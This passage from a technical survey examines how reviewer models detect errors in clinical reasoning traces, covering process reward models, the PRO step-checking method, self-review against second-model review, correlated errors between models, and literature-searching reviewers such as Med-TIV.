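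The estimate is too low for the trained model because its false alarms are unevenly spread. It flags 4.8% of the correct steps in faulty traces, but it raises a false alarm in only 2.0% of wholly correct traces, which have about eight steps each. Most of its false alarms therefore seem to come after a real error, perhaps because it tends to flag valid steps that build on a false premise. These false alarms do not affect the strict score, and they would do little harm in a loop that reruns everything after the first error.

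Models with similar overall detection rates can also differ greatly in how often they find the first faulty step. Gemini 3.1 Pro flags 41.5% of all faulty steps, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B flags 39.4%. But Gemini flags the first one in 67.8% of traces, compared with only 14.2% for the DeepSeek model, which mostly flags errors well after the first. Gemini would therefore be a much better reviewer for a system that has to decide where to restart.

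### What the trained model still misses

The trained model's success depends heavily on the type of error:

| Planted error | Faulty steps flagged |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Reasonable alternative dismissed | 96.8% |
| Irrelevant detail treated as evidence | 95.5% |
| Invented finding | 86.4% |
| Too few diagnoses considered | 84.9% |
| Missed safety check | 68.8% |
| False or outdated medical fact | 67.2% |
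| Skipped prerequisite | 53.4% |

A model could skip a prerequisite, for example, by recommending a scan with contrast dye without mentioning kidney function. It could miss a safety check by recommending a high dose of an anti-inflammatory drug for someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. To catch these errors, as with omissions in AI scribes' notes, the reviewer has to think of something the text does not mention.

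Adding training examples of an error type improves its detection but also increases false alarms. Zheng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size with and without traces that contained safety errors, and found that including those traces raised detection of safety errors by 20.2 percentage points. For skipped prerequisites, the gain was 7.4 points. False alarms on correct traces rose by 1.6 and 1.3 points, respectively, a large increase for a model that raises them in only about 2% of such traces.

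The most troubling result comes from an experiment that swapped the patients by replacing each question with an unrelated one from the same source, while leaving the reasoning unchanged. A reviewer that compared the steps with the patient should have changed many verdicts, because reasoning about one patient rarely suits another. The trained model gave the same verdict on 96.7% of the steps. Even where the planted error was a treatment that did not suit the patient, it kept 96.6% of its verdicts.

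So the reviewer seems to judge a trace mostly by the text of the trace itself. This can work because a trace usually restates the main facts about the patient, and the reviewer can check later steps against them. But if the solver misreads the record in step 1 and reasons consistently from there, the reviewer might well miss the error. Ghafouri's reviewers had the most trouble with misreported values of this kind, even when they had the record.

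Planted errors may also be detectable from their wording. A simple classifier given only the words of a single step, without the patient's details or the rest of the trace, ranked a faulty step as more suspicious than a correct one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had matched the steps in each pair for length and position. Some of the trained model's 92.3% may therefore come from having learned how errors in this benchmark are worded, and its performance on a solver's natural errors could be considerably lower.

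### Where an error arises and where it shows

The usual way to look for the first error is to read forward and stop at the first step that seems unjustified. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that this often picks the wrong step, because an early mistake can look plausible until its consequences appear.

One of their examples is a trace about a 10-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 sensibly explain the immune system's role. Step 5 then refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", which makes no sense because furosemide is a diuretic drug. A forward-checking method identified step 5 as the earliest error, but the correct answer was step 2. However, the mention of furosemide does not clearly follow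 from the claim in step 2, and it seems more like a separate error than a consequence of it.

The PRO method checks each step in two ways. The incoming check tests whether the case and the earlier steps support the step, and the outgoing check tests whether the step provides a valid basis for the next one. A step that passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing check is a mismatch, which forward reading alone would have missed.

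The paper proves two theorems about these checks. The first is that the earliest step at which either check fails never comes later than the earliest failure of the incoming check, and sometimes comes sooner. It cannot come later because including the outgoing check's failures only adds candidates for the earliest step. The second is that no rule using only the incoming results can always find that step, because two traces can have identical incoming results but different outgoing ones, and the rule would give the same answer for both.

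Both theorems are about where an error shows. Neither identifies where it arose, as the paper acknowledges, so PRO needs further work to get from one to the other. It has three stages, all of which use an ordinary language model without extra training:

1. Run both checks on each step until one exposes a problem.
2. At a mismatch, split the two neighbouring steps into smaller pieces and check them again. Drop the alarm if the pieces fit together.
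3. If an alarm remains, have the model propose up to five steps where the error might have started, and keep the step that raised the alarm on the list. Rewrite each candidate, see whether the rewritten step passes both checks, and use the results to choose one.

### Whether the theorems fit clinical text

The outgoing check does not help in the creatinine case. If the reviewer does not know about the factor of 0.85, step 2 passes the incoming check. It also passes the outgoing check, because a clearance of 34.6 supports the statement that 34.6 is above 30. The later steps pass both checks too, so PRO reports no error and never reaches its third stage. If the reviewer knows the factor, step 2 fails the incoming check and forward reading alone finds the error.

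A mismatch between steps would help locate the error, for example if step 2 gave 34.6 and step 3 used 29.4. A reviewer reading forward would object to step 3, and the outgoing check would draw attention to step 2. But such mismatches are more typical of planted errors than of a solver's own.

The outgoing check also looks only at the next step, while clinical reasoning often lists several independent findings before combining them. Suppose the solver adds a line after step 2 saying that the patient has no known drug allergies. The line passes the incoming check because the record supports it, but step 2 fails the outgoing check because the clearance does not support the new line, although nothing is wrong. The proof that the combined checks can raise an earlier alarm assumes a trace of this form, in which every step passes the incoming check and one fails the outgoing check, so the theorem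 holds here even though the earlier alarm is false.

The theorems also treat each check as a definite yes or no, but in practice a language model supplies the verdicts. Every extra check on a correct trace is another chance of a false alarm. If the outgoing check wrongly failed 3% of the time, a correct trace of nine steps, with eight transitions, would have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. The second stage has to correct these false alarms using the same model's judgement.

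### PRO on medical traces

The medical experiment used 450 traces: 225 intact and 225 with errors planted using MedPRMBench's method. With four models as reviewers, Wang, Yang and colleagues compared PRO with a single reading of the whole trace, with PARC, and with a forward-checking method called GoV. In each cell of the table, the left figure is the share of intact traces that the reviewer accepted, and the right figure is the share of faulty traces in which it correctly identified the first error.

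| Reviewer model | Single reading | Forward checks (GoV) | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.7% / 17.8% | 81.8% / 27.6% | 71.1% / 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.9% / 27.1% | 80.4% / 28.9% | 72.4% / 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% / 44.9% | 59.1% / 33.8% | 48.9% / 42.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% / 11.6% | 88.4% / 12.4% | 86.7% / 27.1% |

With all four models, PRO finds the first error more often than forward checking, by 8 to 15 percentage points, but accepts fewer intact traces, as expected from the argument about extra checks. The paper's main score is the harmonic mean of these two rates, which is low if either rate is low. PRO has the highest score with every model, at 41 to 51 points.

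A plain count of correct results is less favourable to PRO. With Qwen2.5-32B, a single reading gives the right result for 262 of the 450 traces and PRO for 250. PRO has the highest count only with Llama 3.3 70B, where it gets 256 right and the next best methods get 241. With the other three models, it mostly misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. That may be worthwhile where a missed error could hurt someone and an unnecessary revision only takes time. But half of these traces were faulty. If only a quarter were, a single reading with Qwen2.5-32B would be right about 78% of the time and PRO about 63%.

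These results also support the suspicion that loose scores are too high. On the loose measure, DeepSeek-V3.2 flags the first error in 82.6% of MedPRMBench's faulty traces. When it has to name the exact step, as it does here, it succeeds 42% to 45% of the time with PRO or a single reading. The two sets of traces differ, so the measure may not explain the whole gap.

PRO does much better in mathematics, where the four models identify the first error in 68% to 81% of faulty solutions to school problems. The clearest support for the theory comes from an artificial addition task with an adjustable number of steps. On the shortest version, Llama 3.3 70B scores 98.4 with PRO and 99.4 with forward checking. On the longest, it scores 56.5 with PRO and 46.6 with forward checking, so PRO's advantage appears when an error can affect more later steps.

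An experiment that removed parts of PRO gives less support to the outgoing check itself. On the school problems, Qwen2.5-32B located 56.3% of the first errors without any of PRO's three components and 68.1% with all of them. With the outgoing check and the closer inspection of mismatches, but without the final choice among candidates, it located 44.9%. The extra alarms made localization worse unless the third stage was there to choose among them. Most of the benefit appears to come from comparing several suspected steps and testing a repair for each, which neither theorem covers.

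### How a process reward model learns

PRO gets its verdicts by prompting a general model. A process reward model, such as the Qwen3-8B that Zheng and colleagues trained, learns from examples with labelled steps. Given the case and the trace so far, it estimates the probability *r* that the latest step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the standard training goal as predicting the position of the first faulty step. The probability that this is step *j* is the probability that all earlier steps are correct and step *j* is not:

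P(first error at step *j*) = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − *r*ⱼ)

Suppose the model gives step 1 of the creatinine trace a score of 0.95 and step 2 a score of 0.30. Its probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.95 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.665. Training increases this probability by raising the score of step 1 and lowering that of step 2. The formula leaves out steps 3 and 4 because, according to the paper, it may be unclear what it means for a step to be correct after the first error. Zheng and colleagues instead train on every step.

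Some models write a critique before giving a verdict. The one in *GenPRM* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, also writes and runs a short program to check the step. This would catch a multiplication error, but if the program also left out the 0.85, it would confirm the incorrect figure of 34.6.

Labels are expensive to produce, and the cheaper methods have characteristic faults. One method, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), cuts a trace off after a given step and has a model complete it many times. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. If the patient's creatinine is 1.0, nearly every completion will reach the full dose with or without the missing factor, so the faulty step will get a nearly perfect score. Zheng and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, in which a sound early step gets a low score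 because the completions go wrong later.

Medical reasoning traces often reach the right answer despite containing wrong steps. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used Kimi-K2.6 to judge the steps Qwen3-8B wrote for medical exam questions, before and after it was trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations. The share of steps with a factual error rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after training, even on questions the model answered correctly both times. The exact percentages depend on the judge, but two clinical experts who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them also found more errors after training. Labelling steps by the final answer alone would mark many of these faulty steps as correct.

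A language model can also label the steps directly. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B the reference answers and definitions of good and bad steps, then had it look for the first error in about 84,000 traces from 14 subjects. They checked 90 traces by hand and estimated that about 75% of the traces were labelled correctly. When they removed the answers and definitions, agreement on the traces first labelled as correct fell from 83% to 7%. They removed both together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The distinction is important in a clinic, where a reviewing model can have the definitions but not the answer.

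Expert review of the labels improves a reward model, though apparently not its ability to find the first error. Zheng and colleagues trained their model three times with physicians' corrections to the labels and three times without. The corrections raised detection of faulty steps from 70.1% to 76.7% and cut the share of correct traces with a false alarm from 5.6% to 2.1%. Strict localization barely changed, at 88.3% with the corrections and 88.5% without. In this benchmark, a model seems to learn to locate the first planted error fairly easily from automatic labels.

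### From mathematics to medicine

Most process reward models were trained on mathematics, where labels are easiest to get, and they transfer poorly to other fields. Zeng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 16 times and used a reward model's step scores to weight the vote among the answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, weighting improved accuracy over a plain majority vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics and 0.3 points in biology.

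MedPRMBench gives a more direct test. Zheng and colleagues first checked that each mathematical reward model could reproduce its published results, and three of six could. They then ran those three on the medical traces:

| Reward model | Training data | Faulty steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematics | 31.7% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Mathematics | 4.7% | 0.3% |
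| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM | Mathematics | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 | Medicine | 83.8% | 60.1% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 4.8% |

The RLHFlow model flags faulty and correct steps at almost the same rate, so its verdicts don't help tell them apart here. The best of the three still misses more than two-thirds of the faulty steps. Medical training alone doesn't make a model reliable either. Med-PRM-Reward, which was trained to judge steps against clinical guidelines, rejects most of the correct ones. The model in the last row has an advantage because its training and test questions come from the same benchmark.

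Transfer from medicine to mathematics works better than the reverse. The medically trained Qwen3-8B scores 55.3 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, although its process labels were all medical. It scored 10.8 before the training, and only three of nine mathematical reward models score higher than 55.3. The gain may come less from medicine than from practice at marking steps. A good score in one field does not predict the score in another, even for models with identical training data. A Llama model with the same medical training scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on the medical test (87.2 against 86.6 overall) but only 25.2 on ProcessBench.

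One proposed remedy is to train a model on something that all subjects share. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains on whether each step follows coherently from the last, instead of on whether it is correct, and reports better results outside mathematics. That may be enough for choosing among several answers, but it looks like the wrong training target for locating a false premise, because the creatinine trace is coherent from step 2 onwards.

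Scoring each step may also not be the best way to judge a whole trace outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues compared models that score each step with models that judge the whole trace, in 14 subjects. In mathematics, step scoring did better among models that give only a score. Across the full range of subjects it had no advantage, and the most reliable model wrote a critique and gave a single verdict. They attribute this to noisy labels and long traces. A trace usually gets the score of its worst step, so each added step is another chance to reject a good trace. If a model accepts each correct step 95% of the time, independently, a correct trace of ten steps passes about 60% of the time.

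The trained Qwen3-8B shows the same weakness when it chooses between traces. Zheng and colleagues had three models each write 64 traces for every question in two sets of medical exam questions. Picking the trace that Qwen3-8B scored highest was less accurate than a plain majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the vote by its scores improved accuracy in all six, but by at most 1.1 percentage points. A single verdict on the whole trace may better predict whether an answer is right, but the solver can't use it to find which step to revise.

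## Self-review compared with review by a second model

The solver itself is the cheapest reviewer to add to a clinical system because the hospital already runs it, and using it sends no patient data to another supplier. But a solver that lacks information about the factor of 0.85 will still lack it when reviewing its own work, whereas a second model might have it.

### The answer key in the early experiments

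In 2023 several papers reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. In those experiments a model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, but the program compared each answer with the key and stopped as soon as one was right. Revision could therefore repair a wrong answer but never damage a right one. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure for up to two rounds, with and without the key:

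| Model and test | First answer | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key would raise accuracy even if the model only guessed after being told its first choice was wrong. The commonsense questions have five options, so two different random picks from the remaining four would include the right answer half of the time. That alone would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to its score with the key.

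Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in the early work, an unfair comparison and a poor first prompt. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's mathematics over two rounds, they produced nine responses per problem and scored 83.0%, but a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. In a constrained-writing task, the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the first answers scored 81.8 and self-review lowered the score to 75.1.

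Those models are long out of date, but self-review is not much more useful with newer ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine non-medical tests. Models gained least from reviewing their own answers, and better solvers gained no more than weaker ones. One probable reason is that recent models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate round of self-review mostly repeats that check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

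### "Are you sure?"

The simplest form of self-review is to ask a model whether it is sure. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, tested this and similar challenges on ten models across seven general tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%.

GPT-4 lost accuracy even though it changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. It started with 88.4% of its answers right and changed 10.4% of those, which lowered its accuracy by about 9.2 percentage points. It also changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, but only 11.6% of its answers were wrong, so these changes could add back at most 3.5 points. The measured net loss was 6.4 points.

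Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The harsher wording is closer to what a solver receives in a review loop, where a rejection means that something is wrong.

According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Samsel and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in medicine. They asked ten models "Are you sure?" about written patient cases without adding any clinical information. Diagnostic accuracy fell, and the models changed more right answers to wrong than wrong to right.

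These experiments challenge correct and incorrect answers alike, so they measure how easily a solver changes its answer when challenged, but not whether a reviewer can tell which answers to challenge.

### One solver, three reviewers

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) directly compared self-review with review by a second model. It was a pilot on 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers, not a clinical study. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged all 100 solutions without the answer key: Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini read the critique and revised the solution once.

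| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected, of 52 | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected but unchanged | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review found the most errors, but its six-point gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was significant (p = 0.0005). The two final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.24), so the pilot does not establish that gpt-oss-20b gives better final answers than self-review.

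Gemini was worse than gpt-oss-20b at choosing which of its own answers to reject. Self-review rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected no right answers that self-review accepted. When Gemini changed an answer, it ended up with the right one in 12 of 24 cases after a critique from gpt-oss-20b and in 9 of 35 after its own. That difference might be due to chance (p = 0.10).

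Two details of the set-up could have affected these figures. Because of a provider's limit on input, the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. Some of the self-reviewer's false alarms may have been complaints about steps it could not see, though the other reviewers had the same limit. Also, 16 of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, and the program counted them as acceptances. This probably lowered its detection rate, but it doesn't explain why it raised so few false alarms. Even if all 16 reviews were of right answers, gpt-oss-20b rejected only one of the other 36 right answers.

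It is less clear whether the different model family explains Tanveer's result. Tanveer used one model per condition, and gpt-oss-20b also raised few false alarms in Ghafouri's hospital tasks, so the result could come from that model's caution in flagging errors as much as from its family.

### Critiques that the solver ignores

In self-review, the reviewer rejected 18 right answers. Gemini returned the same answer in 15 of these cases despite the critique, and changed the other three answers to wrong ones. The damage was low because the solver usually kept its answers, not because the reviewer was reliable.

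If Gemini had changed all 18 answers to wrong ones, accuracy would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, well below the 52% without review. A hospital could see such a drop if it replaced its solver but kept its reviewer. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, models changed between 10% and 69% of their answers when challenged, so the harm done by the same bad critiques could depend heavily on the solver.

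A correct critique also doesn't help if the solver keeps its wrong answer. Gemini correctly rejected 41 wrong answers as reviewer but then kept nine of them as solver. Tanveer cites a larger mathematics experiment by Yang and colleagues in which the more precise reviewer led to worse final results, because its critiques were less likely to change the answer. A test of a review loop should therefore separately record how often the reviewer rejects right answers and how often the solver acts on a rejection.

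Llama 3.1 8B also did no damage, because it accepted nearly everything. It still doubled the amount of text the system had to process.

How much false alarms matter depends on what follows a rejection. Lu and colleagues score reviewers for a system in which the solver discards a rejected answer and starts again until the reviewer accepts one. Their measure, verifier gain, is

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all the solver's answers that are right

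By this measure, the ranking in Tanveer's experiment reverses. Self-review accepted 41 of the original solutions, of which 34 (83%) were right, a gain of 31 points over the solver's 52% accuracy. Review by gpt-oss-20b accepted 72, of which 51 (71%) were right, a gain of 19 points. A false alarm is dangerous when the system returns the solver's rewrite of a right answer unchecked, as in this pilot. If every new answer has to pass the same review, a false alarm mostly adds time. These gains are upper limits, since a solver that cannot solve a problem will keep producing wrong answers until the reviewer accepts one.

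### Medical images and a model's own mistakes

The closest clinical counterpart to this comparison is *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images from five public datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation, and the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

Because a lenient reviewer would accept many wrong answers whoever wrote them, each model also judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had written them. After Jin and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the reviewer had written it. At those odds, a model that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable answers of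 its own.

In the mathematics pilot, by contrast, the self-reviewer was too strict. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't assume that a self-reviewer will be too lenient or too strict. The image models were weak solvers, with an average accuracy of about 41%, so stronger models may accept fewer of their own errors.

When Jin and colleagues hid a model's first answer and had it solve the question again, it repeated the error, or gave a compatible answer, in 79.0% of the cases it had got wrong. This suggests that a preference for its own wording is not the main reason a model accepts its own error. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier text but doesn't change how the model reads the image.

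A reviewer can find the relevant evidence and still miss the error. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) gives an example from school mathematics in which a customer pays Sara nothing for the first four times she mows the lawn. The self-checker copies that condition word for word, then approves a solution in which the customer pays for every mowing.

Self-review can work better when the task is narrower. *VeriHarness* (2026) notes that a model reviewing several finished attempts can investigate where they differ, which it could not do while writing any one of them. If one attempt at the creatinine case gives 34.6 and another gives 29.4, the reviewer can look for the cause of that specific discrepancy.

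Jin and colleagues use this idea in MirageCheck, which rechecks answers that the model has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
2. In a fresh conversation, it sees only the image and that question, and records what it observes.
3. It compares the recorded observation with both answers, in random order. The first answer stands only if the observation supports it.

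This reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 39.5%. But the published averages imply that it also rejected about 38% of right answers, compared with about 16% for ordinary self-review.

### Peer review among medical models

Several models can also review one another. Zhan, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other*, tested this on three sets of medical questions. Their five models, from most to least accurate, were GPT-oss-20B, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B. Each model answered every question and gave its reasoning, and then every model scored every answer from 0 to 5. The system returned the highest-scoring answer, and no model revised anything.

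The best combination of models averaged 82.0%, compared with 77.7% for GPT-oss-20B alone. Zhan and colleagues chose it by trying all 26 combinations on the test questions, which inflates its score, but all five models together still reached 81.4%. A majority vote among the five got only 75.4%, since weaker models could outvote the strongest. The best combination scored two to four percentage points higher than the best single model on each set.

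Some of this gain may come from the extra computation. The five models make 30 calls per question, five for answers and 25 for reviews, while the vote used five. As Huang and colleagues' debate experiment showed, a fair comparison would give the vote the same number of calls. It is unclear whether a vote over 30 answers from GPT-oss-20B would have done as well.

Zhan and colleagues also checked whether the models favoured their own answers. When they excluded each model's score for its own work, accuracy fell slightly in 13 of the 15 combinations they list. The largest falls, of up to 3.2 points, were in groups without GPT-oss-20B. Self-scoring did no visible harm here, perhaps because excluding it meant that only weaker models judged the answers of the strongest model in those groups. An inflated self-score does less harm in a system that compares several answers than in a loop that ends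 when the solver approves its own work.

Discussion among models has a poorer record. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six systems in which language models take the roles of medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. The "radiologist" and the "internist" may be the same model with different instructions. The systems scored higher than a single model in some combinations of system, model and test, but lower in many where the single model was already strong.

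An automated auditor followed the discussions in 14,400 cases. In 98.4% of them, it found at least one point where an agent repeated an initial view without going back to the evidence. One repetition was enough to count a case, and the rate for individual checks was lower, at 86.9%. The auditor was also somewhat strict. In a validation sample of 400, it reported 48 failures that medical experts had not confirmed and missed six that they had. Even so, most of the discussion added little independent checking.

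In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. Later agents accepted the clamp as fact and reasoned from it, and the group eventually agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. In 5.1% of all cases, a correct minority view appeared but the group kept the wrong majority answer. Review sometimes worked. In a case about placing breathing tubes aboard a helicopter, a reviewer objected that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two misplaced tubes, and the discussion changed direction. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to take reassurance from a later agent's agreement only if that agent has gone back to the source and contributed something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim.

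### Whether two models make the same mistakes

A second model is most useful if it gets different cases wrong from the first. Ghafouri's six reviewers tended to miss the same errors, and solvers' mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they were more accurate models.

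Different models can very often make the same mistakes in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

An invented example shows how this affects review. Suppose a solver and a reviewer each get 900 of 1,000 cases right. The reviewer works out its own answer and accepts the solver's if the two match. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 87% of the time, as in the law questions. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will be wrong in 10 of the solver's 100 wrong cases. If they share many gaps in knowledge, it might be wrong in 60.

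| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where both are wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 | 52 |
| Right answers accepted | 810 | 860 |
| Cases rejected | 181 | 88 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 1% | 6% |

In the system with shared errors, an accepted answer is about five times as likely to be wrong. The system would still seem to work better in daily use, because it raises half as many objections and fewer of them are false alarms. Frequent agreement between solver and reviewer is therefore not evidence that the review is safe.

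Medical evidence suggests that real pairs of models lie between these two cases. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) collected 7,010 mistakes from medical conversations with language models and tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 would repeat them. The models reproduced 3,390, or 48%. The rate was 74.1% for patient safety and triage but 2.9% for advice on lifestyle and other non-drug treatment. In a smaller set validated by medical experts, few questions caused every model to fail, so another model often had the knowledge that the first one lacked.

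Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps on average. Lu and colleagues found that a reviewer accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the solver's. Reviewers from other families produced the largest gains from verification. But the gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

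Using a reviewer from a different model family does not guarantee better error detection, however, because some models' errors are harder for any reviewer to detect. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on advanced mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed their own and one another's solutions. All three caught errors more easily in the solutions of Claude, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini both did worst on Gemini's errors, so GPT-5 was better at finding errors in its own solutions than in Gemini's.

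A hospital should therefore test a reviewer on wrong answers from the solver that the reviewer will check, and measure how many it accepts. The hospital should repeat the test whenever it updates either model, because a new version may have different gaps. A third language model may well accept the errors that the first two share, whereas a rule-based check like Ghafouri's can catch some of them. To catch the missing 0.85, one of the models would have to look up the formula.

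## Reviewers that consult guidelines, literature and tools

A reviewer that can look up the Cockcroft-Gault formula doesn't have to remember the factor of 0.85. But it still has to suspect that the formula is wrong, find a passage that gives it in full and recognise that the factor applies to this patient. A reviewer with only a calculator would confirm the figure of 34.6.

### From a claim to a verdict

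Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reviewer called Med-TIV to search the medical literature while it checks a reasoning trace. One of their examples is an exam question about a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer. A week after his first chemotherapy he has ringing in his ears and hearing loss, and the question asks how the drug responsible acts against the cancer. The solver reasons that taxanes, a group of cancer drugs, can damage hearing. Taxanes work by stabilising microtubules, which are part of a cell's internal skeleton, so it picks that option. The review then runs as follows:

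1. Med-TIV singles out the claim to check, which is the identity of the drug. It recalls that doctors often treat this cancer with cisplatin, a drug the solver never mentioned.
2. It searches for the common side effects of cisplatin. The search engine returns the three closest matches from about 24 million passages of PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks.
3. It reads that cisplatin damages hearing, goes through the four options and concludes that cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA.
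4. It compares this with the solver's answer and gives the verdict 0, meaning that the trace contains an error.

The program discards the trace that Med-TIV rejected and takes a majority vote among the accepted traces, so the solver gets no feedback. A review loop could instead send the solver the critique, which in this case includes the right drug and the right option.

Before searching for anything, the model recalled that bladder cancer patients often get cisplatin. That fact exposed the error, so the search mattered less here than it seems to. A reviewer without that fact might have searched for whether taxanes damage hearing, found that they can, and accepted the trace.

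### How Med-TIV learns

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had already published a large set of labelled medical reasoning traces in *Med-PRM*. Med-TIV was trained on 20,000 of them in each of two rounds, half correct and half incorrect. The training used only the label for each whole trace, not the labels for single steps.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Med-TIV reviews the same trace several times, and each attempt earns

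reward = correctness × format

Correctness is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Format is normally 1, but drops to 0.25 if the output contains too many answers and to 0 if it breaks the required layout. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of five attempts reach the right verdict in the right format, the average is 0.4, so the two successes score +0.6 and the three failures −0.4. If all five succeed or all five fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing, so the program replaces such traces with others on which the verdicts differ.

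This reward does not depend on the quality of the search, so a correct guess after an irrelevant search receives the same reward as a correct verdict based on the decisive passage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may lead to redundant or poorly chosen searches.

### Where Med-TIV's gain comes from

The headline result is that Med-TIV improves a small solver, Qwen2.5-7B, by 23.5% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. In percentage points the gain is 14.3, and part of it comes from letting the solver answer each question up to 32 times:

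| Solver | One attempt | Majority vote | Vote after Med-TIV's review | Added by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% | 8.9 points |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 0.7 points |

The review helps the weakest solver a lot and the other two very little. All three end up at about 75% or 76%, which may be close to the limit of what this reviewer can judge.

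The reviewer was also built on a stronger model than the one it reviewed. Med-TIV is a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scores about 71% on MedQA unaided, ten points more than Qwen2.5-7B. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, a plain vote among 64 answers from Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.9%. Prompts may differ between the two papers, but a hospital with both models could apparently have got nearly the same accuracy by having Llama answer the questions.

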